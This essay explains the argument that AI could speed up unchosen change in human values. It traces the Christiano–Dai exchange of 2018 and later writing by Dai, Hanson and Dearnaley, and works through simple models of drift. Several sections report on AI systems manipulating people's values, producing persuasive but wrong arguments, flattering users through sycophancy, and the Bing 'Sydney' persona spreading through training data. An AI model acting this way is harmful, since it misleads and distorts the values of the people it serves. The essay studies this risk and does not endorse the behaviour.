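# Could rapid, AI-driven change erode human values? The value drift argument and its evidence

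## The argument and where it comes from

People's values change over their lives and from one generation to the next. Writers on AI safety call such change *value drift* when nobody chose it, and some of them worry that artificial intelligence could speed it up so much that humanity would lose much of what would make its future worth having. This might happen even if AI systems do what people want, which distinguishes it from the more familiar worry about AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

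Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a compact statement of the argument in November 2018, in an exchange of comments with Wei Dai, who writes mostly on philosophy and AI risk. Christiano was the less worried of the two and was trying to reconstruct the case behind Dai's concern.

### The terms

A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake and would use power to bring about. A mother's wish for her son to flourish is a value if she would want it just as much knowing she would never hear from him again. Her view that a certain school suits him is a belief about facts, and her annoyance with its headmaster is a passing opinion. Either can change while she still wants her son to flourish.

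Value drift happens when the values of a person or society change over time in ways that nobody chose and that the earlier holders might not endorse. Suppose the young people of a village move to the city for work, and two generations later nobody in their families cares about tending the ancestors' graves. Nobody decided on that change, and the grandparents would probably have objected to it, though they wouldn't necessarily have been right.

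Value corruption is Dai's term for change that makes values worse or mistaken, for instance through manipulation or through situations that people cannot handle. "Drift", by contrast, leaves open whether the change is bad. The standard example of corruption is an official who takes office wanting to serve the public and, after ten years of unchecked power, mostly wants obedience. Christiano avoided the word "corruption". He said that people who hear it tend to think the speaker wants values to stay the same, and that it suggests a clearer line between good and bad change than anyone knows how to draw. Dai accepted this and added that "drift" invites the same misunderstanding.

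Neither man wanted values to stand still. Value lock-in, the lasting fixing of one set of values, would prevent drift, but it would also prevent correction. If a government built its present moral code into every future AI system and left nobody the means to revise it, the mistakes in that code would become permanent.

Subjective time measures how much thinking and social change takes place, regardless of how much calendar time passes. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research, argument and invention in one calendar year, that year would contain about ten subjective years. By this measure, a "generation" of change could take less than twenty-five or thirty calendar years.

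The definition of aligned AI comes from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the post under which the exchange took place. By this definition, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In Christiano's example, an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI has made a mistake, but it is aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted.

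### Dai's objection

Christiano's apple example shows how much his definition of alignment leaves out. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. An aligned AI can also make moral and psychological errors. Christiano did not count fixing these errors as part of alignment, except insofar as an AI that is trying to help would try to fix them anyway. He thought "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy" were separate problems that should have separate names. The subproblems that a broader definition would add seemed to him much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

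Dai objected to the ranking. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had explained the definition as a split between an AI's motivation and its competence. Dai thought the split was a useful way to break up a large problem, but it put two problems he considered crucial and urgent on the competence side, where readers would take them to be less important. These were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems.

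Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to covertly settle research priorities, and he withdrew the remark about urgency. He also agreed that the problem was real. New technology, younger generations replacing older ones, and the need to stay economically and militarily competitive could all, he said, move a society's values in directions its members would not endorse. He thought these problems would exist without AI, but that AI might make them critical sooner without speeding up the solutions, so that people could do less work on them before then. This was the core of the argument he wrote out a little later.

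He said his reason for putting alignment first was "entirely quantitative". He gave a better than one in three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years, and in those scenarios he expected misalignment to destroy perhaps 20% of the total value of the future. A third of 20% is a little under 7%, or about 0.3% of the future's value lost per year over 20 years. Work to influence society's values in other ways seemed to him maybe 10 times less cost-effective.

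Dai's numbers were very different. He thought well-motivated AI that corrupts human values posed as large an existential risk as badly motivated AI, and he put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years. Dai's figure is a probability of catastrophe, whereas Christiano's 20% is the share of value he expected to lose. If the catastrophe destroys nearly all value, the two figures are close, and Dai was in effect claiming that nobody was working on a second danger as large as the one Christiano worked on. Dai admitted that he did not know how to argue for his figure, or how to calculate even roughly the benefit of another researcher.

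### The six steps

Christiano replied that a risk this large should have some positive argument behind it. He outlined one for alignment: AI built with present understanding might well not try to do what people want; sufficiently competent AI would probably shape the future according to its intentions; understanding might not improve before AI became that capable; and people might build it anyway. He then tried to outline a similar argument for value corruption, in six steps.

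1. Human values may be very sensitive to changes in people's environment. There are three ways in which this could be bad. (a) Past variation was itself a problem, because we care mostly about the particular values we have. (b) Values have "hardened" against the kinds of shift that occur in nature, and will drop to some lower default level of robustness under new kinds. (c) Ordinary variation is acceptable on decision-theoretic grounds, because people alive today owe their own values to earlier shifts, but this excuse does not extend to new kinds.
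2. If so, values could change quite fast in subjective time. The change within one generation might move them far enough to reduce value by 50%, provided that values have not hardened against it and that no decision-theoretic reason excuses it.
3. There is perhaps a 50% chance that AI will accelerate the kinds of change that lead to drift radically more than it accelerates the understanding of how to prevent drift (prevention understanding, for short).
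4. People might use a good prevention understanding, and it might largely determine how well they prevent drift. Christiano allowed that some other foreseeable feature of institutions might matter instead.
5. If so, it matters a lot how good that understanding is when AI arrives. Several generations' worth of subjective time might pass before anyone can do enough new work to make the old understanding obsolete.
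6. The present understanding may not be good, and there may be a realistic prospect of a much better one.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a danger, and steps 4 to 6 concern whether work done in advance would reduce it. Someone could accept the danger but doubt that research is the remedy. The argument is divided this way because Christiano was trying to work out how many people should work on the problem, as well as how worried to be.

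Step 1 needs the most explanation. Under (a), human values have eroded throughout history, at least by today's standards, and AI need only make the same thing happen faster. Under (b), the future could be dangerous even if history is quite reassuring. People have long experience of hunger, war, migration and bad rulers, and their values may have become somewhat resistant to the effects. They have no experience of, say, an AI companion that has studied them for ten years and never tires. This resistance to familiar kinds of change is called *hardening*, and the fear is that it does not extend to unfamiliar ones.

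Christiano mentions the decision-theoretic variant, (c), only in a parenthesis in his comment. The argument seems to be roughly that if every earlier generation had successfully resisted changes to its values, nobody would hold the values we now want to protect. A person who asks what policy all generations should follow, and who sees that she gained from her predecessors' tolerance of change, may therefore have reason to extend the same tolerance to her successors. This reasoning covers the kind of change that produced her values, but it is much less clear that it covers a kind that no earlier generation went through.

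If historians found that values change greatly with circumstances, that would directly support variant (a). It would support (b) and (c) only when combined with the claim that AI brings a new kind of change, not just more of the old kind. Christiano did not say which variant he found most plausible, and the 50% in Step 2 covers only change that gets past both protections.

Christiano called the story "kind of conjunctive". A conjunctive argument needs several claims to all be true, so doubt about any of them makes the conclusion less likely. If four independent claims are each 70% likely, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. This concern applies partly here, since Steps 2 and 5 both begin with "if so". But the three variants under Step 1 are alternatives, so a reader who rejects two of them can still make the argument using the third. Christiano did not treat the conjunction as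 a refutation. He expected people to try several arguments of this shape, then look for the steps that most of them share, or for a deeper cause of concern that generates many different arguments.

Only two of the steps have numbers: the size of the loss per generation and the chance that AI speeds up change more than understanding. Christiano introduced both with "perhaps" and derived neither. They are a careful person's guesses in a comment thread, so the argument is better read as a list of things to find out than as an estimate.

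### What "10 times" meant

Christiano then gave two objections to the argument he had just made: people who care about drift may already know roughly how to shelter their values from competitive pressure, and most people do not care about drift at all. Dai responded to the second by asking how the loss from drift could be only 2% if most people do not care how their values change.

Dai inferred the 2% by dividing Christiano's figure of a 20% loss from misalignment by 10. Christiano answered that the factor of 10 was an estimate of cost-effectiveness, not of the total value at risk. Cost-effectiveness depends on both how much value is at stake and how much of it one more researcher could save. If research on drift were a tenth as likely to help, drift could threaten as much value as misalignment and still be 10 times less cost-effective to work on. Christiano added that the point about general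 indifference concerned the returns to research, and that indifference might even raise the returns to advocacy. He gave no overall figure in the exchange for the loss that drift would cause, so it is a mistake to attribute the 2% to him.

They disagreed less about what to do than their estimates suggest. Dai guessed that about 20 people worked full time on AI motivation, and he knew of none working full time on value corruption. He argued that even if value corruption were a 10 times smaller risk, at least two people should work on it by a simple rule of proportion. Christiano thought that roughly right and said he would be happy with about 10 times as many people on motivation as on value drift, which also gives two if 20 work on motivation. He said he would support and gladly fund work on value drift, and that it was a leading contender for what he would do himself if alignment came to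 look unappealing.

### How AI might corrupt values

The six steps do not specify a mechanism. In the same thread, Dai posted part of a draft describing a possible one, and he published an expanded version in December 2018. It starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. They often behave badly after a distributional shift, when they meet conditions unlike those of their training. They are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or constructed to make them fail, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that a classifier misidentifies. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgements to be free of similar faults, which an aligned AI could trigger unintentionally.

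AI systems could erode human values by giving people so much power so quickly, or putting them in situations so strange, that their moral development cannot keep up. Their values would then no longer apply, or would give more or less random answers. Dai described this as an AI-assisted version of "power corrupts." AI could also create temptations that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, like today's video games and social media but more powerful.

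A subtler danger comes from AI trying to please people. An AI that tries to discover what people most want must search many possibilities for those people rate highest. Some will rate highly because they are good and others because of flaws in human judgement, and the search alone does not separate the two. An AI might also produce moral or philosophical arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, either because someone asked for them or because it was sincerely trying to help.

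Dai conceded that some of this would happen without AI, since people invent new addictions on their own. His claim, which matches Step 3, was that AI would by default make it much worse, because it would speed up such technologies more than progress in handling them safely.

None of these routes requires bad intentions. A reader of the post objected, roughly, that a well-meaning and very intelligent AI would see the danger and avoid it. Dai replied that such an AI will still face choices it cannot settle from what it knows of its user's values, and it may have no way to ask about them without risking corrupting the user. A cautious AI would then fail to act or make a long series of poor but safe-looking decisions, while a less cautious one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to. Other people may also not share Dai's concern, in which case AI systems aligned with them would not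 share it either.

The remaining route is deliberate manipulation. Dai expected a world with many AI systems, some unaligned and others aligned to rival owners, where people would benefit from using their own AIs to shift other people's values in their favour. He thought attack would be easier than defence. An AI can learn to manipulate because it is easy to check whether the target has adopted the new values or begun to act on them. An AI that is supposed to protect someone has to tell manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody has a good test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would severely limit one's own moral growth. Dai also thought that people who are sure of a simple goal would have an advantage, because they can tell an AI to block every message that might change their minds, while people who are morally uncertain and hope to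 learn can't.

Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong outside familiar environments, but argued that people can also reason explicitly, and that explicit reasoning has coped well with environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Adversarial examples, by contrast, fool image classifiers with inputs very close to their training data. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other and produce a useful feeling of confusion when they disagree. He doubted that this check would hold under heavier pressure than humans can exert, since both can err in the same direction and either can overrule the other. He cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people had got past the check with merely human means.

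Christiano did not dispute that some inputs lead people to behave badly by their own considered standards, and he thought that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. But he saw little more in the analogy, because the remedies available for people differ so much from those for software. The analogy changed Dai's view more. He had previously thought of human failures as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases. Now he suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly everywhere around it. The two views agree about ordinary life, where people mostly stay inside that region, but differ on how far people can safely leave it. The same difference separates hardening in Step 1(b) from a more general toughness.

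### Dai's writing in 2025 and 2026

Dai has kept returning to the problem and has grown more pessimistic. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of risks that he had spent years trying to make others see. Several of the routes from 2018 reappear there under the heading of human-AI safety, including distributional shift and both intentional and unintentional manipulation. He has changed one entry to say that power may corrupt human values "or reveal" them. If power reveals them, an AI that gave people vast resources would expose the values they already had without changing them. That would be a catastrophe without any drift, so preventing drift would not avert it.

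The list also includes the idea that "morality is scary", by which Dai means that human morality often results from status games that amplify random aspects of human value. He came to this idea through the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. If people hold many of their values because sincere belief is the easiest way to signal virtue, their values will change whenever the most rewarding signal changes. This can happen so fast that Dai wondered whether "drift" was the right word. The account supports Step 1 without relying on AI. Dai has pointed out that it is also hard to discuss, because nobody gains status by admitting to a status game. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that the careful scepticism that his own online community rewards with status must look as absurd from outside as any other status game.

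The word "legibilize" refers to a distinction from his previous post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, between dangers that decision-makers can recognise and dangers that they cannot. Company leaders who consider only the legible problems may wrongly conclude that it is safe to go ahead. In his November 2025 list, Dai admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about making every problem on it clear to the relevant people. He thought it might achieve more to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see, which makes it very risky to decide based only on the ones they can.

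Dai's reports on Step 6, the state of present understanding, are bleak. He could name only one professional philosopher, Amanda Askell, who worked in AI alignment or closely with alignment researchers. Six years earlier he had published a list of alignment problems that philosophers could help with. A few wrote to say they found it helpful, but he knew of no concrete work that followed. He compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. He thought it was worse in one respect, because physics has settled results that an engineer can learn. Dai says he is an outsider to both academic philosophy and the AI companies, so he may have missed some philosophers who do this work.

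On Step 3, Dai has gone further than the original argument. Christiano imagined that AI would speed up both change and understanding, but change more. Dai thinks that AI could set understanding back, because training works best with very large amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy and long-range strategy offer neither. The resulting systems may be better at producing plausible arguments, and at convincing people that their own bad ideas are good, than at making real progress. As early signs, he cites sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter, and "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that conversations with a chatbot seem to feed. He is now reluctant to give a figure like the 20% of 2018, but he calls himself about as pessimistic as the philosopher William MacAskill, whose reported estimate is that the future, if humanity survives, will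 have 5–10% of the value it could have had. That pessimism covers every way a surviving civilisation might fall short, of which value corruption is only one.

Dai's preferred remedy is a long pause in AI development, possibly of several decades. Without one, he thinks it likely that at least one of the AI risks that do not involve a takeover will remain unsolved. He also expects that it will be too late to halt the transition if AI systems come to surpass people in most areas while their philosophy lags or goes wrong. He later suggested one narrow exception in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026): AI systems with enough strategic sense might notice that they are too weak at philosophy or alignment to continue safely, and help people arrange a pause. He warned that this could backfire if those systems are not themselves aligned.

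In one comment, Dai also gave a reason to doubt his own position on Step 3. Science and technology have to wait for experiments, but philosophy and strategy mostly do not, so he thought it plausible that AI could accelerate philosophical progress much more than technical progress. He was not sure what followed from this.

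## Simple models of how far values could move

Dai was unsure what would follow if AI sped up philosophy more than technology. A small calculation gives an answer and shows how much the argument depends on numbers nobody has measured. Figures below that are not attributed to anyone are illustrations, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The race between change and understanding

Suppose that a usable prevention understanding needs N research-years, where one research-year is the progress that researchers would make in a calendar year without AI. AI then makes drift-driving change run *a* times as fast as before, and prevention research *b* times as fast. The research takes N/b calendar years. Each of those years contains *a* years' worth of change, so society goes through aN/b years of change before the understanding is ready. With 25 years to a generation, this gives

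generations of change before prevention is ready = aN / (25b)

If N = 50, a = 10 and b = 2, the research takes 25 calendar years, which contain 250 years' worth of change, or 10 generations. If change and research both ran at ten times their normal speed, the research would take five calendar years, and only 2 generations of change would pass. At a hundred times normal speed, the research would take six months, but there would still be 2 generations of change. The amount of change therefore depends on the ratio a/b, not on the overall speed of AI. In the case Dai thought possible, say a = 10 and b = 20, AI would protect people from drift, because only one generation of change would pass, less than in a world without AI.

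The formula also explains Step 5. Each research-year completed before the acceleration begins means a/b fewer years of change for society, or five fewer in the first example. Ten research-years done in advance would cut the total change from 10 generations to 8.

The two speedups cancel out only if AI can accelerate all of the research, and it may not be able to. A study of how ten years with an AI companion change a person's values takes ten years. Suppose that AI cannot shorten 10 of the 50 years of research, but speeds up the other 40 and social change by the same factor. If that factor is ten, 5.6 generations' worth of social change happens before the research is done. If it is a hundred, almost 42 generations' worth does. So AI that accelerates everything evenly is harmless only if people can learn about value change mostly by thinking, or from data they already have. Dai's point about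 experiments applies to philosophy, but research on the psychology of value change may often have to wait for experiments.

### Losing half the value in each generation

Christiano guessed that one generation of unprotected change might reduce value by 50%, but he did not say what a second generation would do. If each generation destroys the same share L of the remaining value, the fraction left after g generations is (1 − L)^g. With L at 50%, two generations leave 25% and ten leave about 0.1%. The table starts from that case and changes one assumption at a time.

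| Assumption changed | Generations | Loss per generation | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (N = 50, a = 10, b = 2) | 10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Prevention needs half the research (N = 25) | 5 | 50% | 3% |
| Research keeps pace with change (a = b) | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Smaller loss | 10 | 10% | 35% |
| Much smaller loss | 10 | 1% | 90% |
| Half the value depends on things that never shift | 10 | 50% once, then none | 50% |

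The result depends most on L, the loss per generation, mainly because nobody knows L even roughly. N, a and b matter only through the number of generations, so doubling N has the same effect as doubling a or halving b. Raising L from 1% to 50% changes the outcome as much as multiplying the number of generations by about seventy. Christiano's other figure, the 50% chance in Step 3 that AI speeds up change radically more than understanding, matters much less. With an even chance of ten generations or two, about 13% of the value remains on average.

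A high loss per generation is an awkward premise for concern about AI in particular. If each generation halved the value of the future, there would have been reason for alarm long before AI. Society would keep only a quarter of the value even if research kept pace with change, so change that outpaces research could destroy at most that remaining quarter. At a 10% loss per generation, society would keep 81% if research kept pace and 35% if it did not, so AI's contribution is much larger. At 1%, AI's contribution is small again.

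Hardening would avoid this problem. If it holds, ordinary generations do little damage to values, the 50% applies only to new kinds of change, and the whole loss can be attributed to AI. The argument therefore depends on hardening more than its place as one of three variants under Step 1 suggests.

Compounding assumes that every generation loses the same share of the remaining value and that none of it is recovered. But some values may be fragile and others sturdy, as in the last row of the table. In that case all the loss occurs in the first generation, and after ten generations about 500 times as much value is left as compounding predicts. Later generations might also recover values that earlier ones dropped. Alternatively, values may depend on one another, so that when a society stops caring about honesty, its friendship and science soon become worth less too. The loss would then speed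 up. Christiano's figure for a single generation is consistent with all of these cases. Choosing among them would require evidence on whether a second upheaval affects the same values as the first.

### Wandering off and being pulled back

How much is lost also depends on the path that values take. Imagine a society's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for how much people care about family, another for animals, and so on. In a *random walk*, the point takes a step of typical length s in a random direction each generation. Steps often partly undo one another, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of time:

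distance after g generations = s√g

In *mean reversion*, something pulls the point back towards a fixed place, which here would be human nature: the wants and sympathies that people inherit biologically. Let r be the share of any displacement that survives from one generation to the next. If values begin at that fixed place,

distance after g generations = s√[(1 − r^(2g)) / (1 − r²)]

As g grows, this levels off at s/√(1 − r²). If s = 1 and r = 0.8, a fifth of any displacement disappears each generation. After ten generations, the random walk is typically 3.2 steps from its starting point and the pulled path is 1.7 steps away. After a hundred generations, the random walk is typically 10 steps away, while the pulled path is still at 1.7.

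If value halves with each step of distance, 50% is lost in the first generation on either path, as Christiano guessed. At the typical distance after ten generations, 11% of the value remains on the random walk and 32% on the pulled path. If values moved ten steps in a straight line, 0.1% would remain. Simply compounding the 50% loss can therefore amount to assuming that every generation moves values in the same direction.

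Telling the two paths apart takes a long record. After two generations the typical distances are 1.4 and 1.3, a difference too small for any real survey to detect. Researchers could use half a century of good data to estimate how large the steps are, but they would learn little about whether anything pulls values back.

### Hanson's doubts about AI's role

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2018 that values drift without any obvious limit. He divided the causes of what happens in any part of the universe into the preferences of the actors who can influence it, their relative power, and the constraints that nature imposes. He thought people may be content with changes that come from nature's constraints, but most would like influence to stay with actors whose values are close to their own. Instead, the distance between a period's values and later ones has kept growing, in what looked to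 him like a random walk.

He listed several influences on how values move. Values embedded in entrenched systems change less, and values that win contests spread. Civilisation as a whole gains influence over the world as it grows. Much of the remaining change is close to random: power passes between groups for reasons unrelated to their values, individuals change in complicated ways, and whole cultures change together. All of these influences depend on background conditions such as technology and wealth.

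Hanson thought many of these processes run at roughly the speed of social change. That speed has risen mostly in a few sudden jumps, with the arrival of culture, farming and industry. He expected another jump within a few centuries, when machines can outcompete people at nearly all jobs, and much faster value drift after it. His claims so far are premises for Steps 1 and 2. But he gave no measurements for the random walk, and some of his readers doubted it. One thought that human nature supplies default values, such as the prohibition of murder, to which societies tend to return. Another observed that a random walk along a line eventually returns to its starting point, but one in many dimensions may never do so.

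Hanson still did not see why people who fear drift should be especially concerned with AI. He saw no clear limit to the values people might adopt, because human cultures are already so plastic, and he expected the first AI systems to need fairly human-like values because they would fill roles close to human ones. But the six steps are about how far values move before anyone knows how to prevent it, and a species whose values could eventually move very far has more reason to care about that.

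Hanson's other reply was about discounting, which means giving less weight to what happens further in the future. He thought altruistic concern should fall with the amount of change, not the number of years. A person who cares half as much about people ten generations of change away should care half as much whether those generations take 250 years or 25. This agrees with the race calculation, in which speed alone makes no difference. But the ratio a/b still matters, because a person who discounts this way would still rather face 2 generations of unprotected change than 10. Hanson could ignore the ratio because he did not expect prevention to succeed at any speed. He thought a world government might stop drift but was too difficult and dangerous to attempt for now. In the formula, he took N to be so large that drift wins whatever a and b are.

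### Drift when selection weakens

Hanson later became much more alarmed, though about a somewhat different danger. In 2024 he told an audience at Manifest, a forecasting festival, that cultural drift scared him. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary of the talk, starts with the claim that competition between species contributes more to adaptation than competition within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures, and that competition between cultures has nearly stopped.

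*Our Big Oops* sets out his argument in more detail. Cultures stay adapted when there are many of them and the failures die out, provided that neither the cultures nor their circumstances change too fast. Three hundred years ago, Hanson says, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed the poorly adapted ones. Nations, and later a single worldwide elite, have since absorbed nearly all of them. Peace and wealth now let maladaptive norms survive, activists push for changes unrelated to survival, and the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. Technology and business practice still improve because one firm can try something new alone. Norms about marriage, children or status are harder to change alone, and Hanson thinks they are becoming maladaptive.

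His main example is falling fertility. He projects that population and the economy will peak and shrink, that innovation will stop, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, will come to dominate the world. At that rate, a group would grow more than 30,000-fold in three centuries.

Critics have mostly attacked the part about innovation. One reader of the 2024 summary called it obviously untrue that technical progress is a linear function of population, and the reply was that the best models and data do show innovation falling as population falls. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a sympathetic writer who had interviewed Hanson, points out that the economist Charles Jones did not offer his model of population and growth as a forecast. It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution.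 Boyd thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend much less on population size, and that he would worry more if humanity were down to 100,000 people. Hanson replied that Boyd probably did not know the relevant economics. The writer accepts that modern culture is badly adapted, but does not trust anyone's models over a century or two.

Norms could drift just as far in a society that kept inventing things, so this dispute matters less for value drift than the difference in how Hanson and Christiano define a bad change. Hanson counts a change as bad when it makes a culture less likely to last, and Christiano when it destroys what people care about. A society could turn against slavery and have fewer children, and its members might regard both changes as gains. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, another post on Hanson's blog, made the related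 objection that most people alive in 1500 would have been horrified by modern society, yet few people now wish that the people of 1500 had got their way.

Hanson's later work also changes the comparison between the two paths. He thinks that some drift is random and some is a return to human nature. Farming cultures had pushed people away from the habits of foragers, and *Staying Like Foragers* holds that weak selection has let them drift back to ways that their genes still make more natural. In that case, the pull toward human nature moves values away from where they are now. Suppose that today's values lie five steps from human nature, with the same r of 0.8 as before. After ten generations they have typically moved 4.8 steps from where they started, against 3.2 on the random walk. Human nature limits how far values can travel in the long run, but the pull toward it may make people lose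 hard-won departures they cherish, such as concern for distant strangers, sooner than random drift would.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argued that human-level AI would add to selection only if AI systems could develop cultures independently of human ones. More recently, he said he was a bit more optimistic about solving cultural drift if such AI arrives before civilisation declines. Readers replied that the best-adapted AI cultures might leave people out. One added that AI cultures competing in markets would reshape those markets, so they would have no fixed standard to adapt to. Even if Hanson's remedy restored adaptation, it might not preserve human values.

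### When AI follows the values it changes

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2026 that aligned AI might entirely remove the pull of human nature. At present, he says, people share a largely fixed set of inherited wants, which pull culture back when it drifts. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could let people change those wants. He mentions genetic engineering, implants, individually tailored persuasion, and drugs that strengthen or weaken a desire, as Ozempic reduces hunger. If people can change the point that values return to in the mean-reversion model, values can again drift without limit.

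Dearnaley adds a feedback loop in which what an aligned AI provides changes what people want, and the AI then adjusts to the new wants. He compares this to a self-driving car with a weather vane on the front and instructions to drive wherever the vane points. The AI could try to work out what people would have wanted without its influence, but he doubts that this question has an answer once AI is part of everything people do. The loop could settle, oscillate, run away in one direction or behave chaotically. He fears a random walk in which most people endorse each step after reflection, but the people at the start would have rejected where it ends. He put the chance of this at roughly 50%, which he called an informed guess.

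A toy model shows why the loop is hard to notice from inside. In each round, an AI misreads people's values by one unit, and people shift a tenth of the way towards what it gives them. The AI then reads the new values and repeats the process. If the errors point in random directions, a hundred rounds move values about one unit. If the errors all point the same way, perhaps towards wants that are easy to satisfy, values move ten units. In both cases, comparing the AI with its users' current values would never show an error of more than one unit.

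One commenter thought that Dearnaley had assumed a strangely foolish superintelligence. An AI able to understand this argument would see the danger and would not let the future drift into worthlessness. At the very least, it could cure diseases, improve the world by present standards, arrange for nobody to build another superintelligence, and switch itself off. The commenter also argued that people should revise their means as they learn more, but that a rational agent has almost no reason to change its ends, so a good AI would lock in those ends without doing people a disservice.

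Dearnaley answered that many people could not say which of their wants are ends, and that some want their ends to change. Dieters pay hundreds of dollars a month to weaken a basic bodily appetite, and many Christians aim to become better Christians, which partly means wanting different things. An AI that respects people's wishes would help them make such changes and then act on their new wants. He agreed that designers can probably solve the problem if they think about it beforehand and build in a safeguard.

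Foresight therefore helps only if the AI also has a reason to act on it. An AI that answers to whoever is currently alive can predict the drift perfectly, explain it to them, and still help them drift if they do not mind. Christiano suspected that most people do not mind. The commenter's AI avoids this only through value lock-in. The commenter's reply also concerns superintelligence, and people will have lived with weaker systems for some time before then. A comment on *value drift threat models* argues that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause drift, and that even aligned AI systems bring this risk until they are smart enough to anticipate it.

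### Culture that does not need human hosts

Dearnaley's loop operates through what individual people want, while *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in culture as a whole, which could operate even if no AI system tried to change anyone's mind. In the paper's account, ideas, practices and values are variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they benefit the people who hold them, as recipes and ways of settling quarrels do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, every variant has needed people to hold it and pass it on. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to its neighbours, which roughly limited how harmful a successful creed could be.

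AI could weaken that limit, since it is the first technology that might take over every part people play in making, choosing and passing on culture. Suppose a creed gains 5% more followers each generation by conversion but causes its communities to lose 10% of their members. Its following shrinks by about 5% a generation, and after twenty generations about a third of it remains. If AI systems can keep and pass on the creed as well as people can, the loss of members no longer holds it back. Its 5% advantage then makes it more than two and a half times as common after twenty generations, even though it harms its human followers just as much as before.

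Kulveit and colleagues expect selection to begin favouring whatever AI systems can easily understand and transmit. Their early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and journalists wrote about it. This text went into the training data of later models, including other companies', and some of them would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The case shows that AI systems can help a cultural pattern spread, but people spread it too, because they found it entertaining, so it does not show a pattern surviving at the expense of its hosts.

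Speed is a separate danger in their account, and would remain even if human tastes still decided what spreads. AI could test huge numbers of variants to see which hold attention, and might find more compelling conspiracy theories or more absolute moral creeds than slow human transmission ever has. Societies have usually developed what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" to such things, as they slowly did to spam and online radicalisation. These antibodies are a concrete form of hardening, which might fail when change is fast because it depends on experience that takes people time to gain. A society that needs ten years to learn to resist each new kind of manipulation is unprotected half the time if a new kind arrives every twenty years. If one arrives every two years, the society will typically be learning to resist about five at once.

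## When a change in values counts as a loss

According to step 2, one generation of change might reduce value by 50%. Checking that figure requires a way to measure how much a set of values is worth, which Christiano's argument does not provide. Suppose that over the next sixty years most people stop minding whether their closest friend is a person or an AI. Whether that change counts as a loss depends on the standard one applies, and there are at least four candidates.

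### Whose judgement counts

The simplest standard is people's present values. Most people today would probably dislike the change, so by this standard it counts as a loss. The standard is easy to apply, but a slave-owning society that applied it would have counted abolition as a loss. It also fits badly with many people's present wish to become wiser. A widespread feeling that values are getting worse is weak evidence that they are, because people tend to see moral decline.

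A more forgiving standard is what people today would endorse if they knew more and had time to think it through. By this standard, friendship with AI is a loss only if they would still object once they understood what such friendships are like. Hanson and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued about a similar test in a series of recorded conversations on AI, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the modern world and come to endorse most of its attitudes, including its rejection of slavery. Hanson replied that the visitor would hate that people have abandoned his gods, neglect their family lines, talk back to their elders and put romance before duty. Mowshowitz thought many of the old attitudes had been practical, and that people worshipped Apollo to get something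 in return and would stop once they saw that it did nothing. Hanson doubted that most people regard their own views on marriage, war or death as means to an end.

The two could not settle this, because nobody can run the experiment, and even a successful run would be hard to interpret. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested to Hanson that Plato, given ten years in the present, might come to find it ordinary. But ten years in a strange place can also make a person's values drift. Plato might have learned something or just got used to the present, and the reflective standard only works if someone can tell which.

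Reflection may also have no single result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that human minds, like AI systems, are messy collections of loosely connected parts, and that the values they reach may depend on small details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. If so, people could end up endorsing any of a range of values on reflection, and a change is clearly a loss only if it falls outside that range.

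A third possible standard is moral truth, if there is any. By this standard, everyone could be wrong about AI friends, both today and in sixty years. Drift would be a gain whenever it moved people towards the truth. It would be only a temporary problem if societies that survive long enough eventually find the truth and act on it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about which futures are worth aiming for, gives reason to doubt that they will. A permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it in case it changed his mind.

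The paper also considers a subtler reason for hope. People soon run out of ways to spend money on themselves, but they can always spend more on doing good, so in a very rich future even a weak wish to do good might direct most spending. However, the paper notes that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own more than anyone else. People might also spend their surplus on a mistaken ideal, for example by building endless temples to a favourite god.

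The last candidate is the values of whoever is alive later. By this standard, the people of sixty years from now have lost nothing, because they are content with their AI friends. No lasting change could count as a loss, and manipulation would become good once it had changed people's values. Step 2 must rely on a different standard, because under this one the 50% would always be zero. Later people's opinions still matter as evidence, because they will have had AI friendships and most of today's critics have not.

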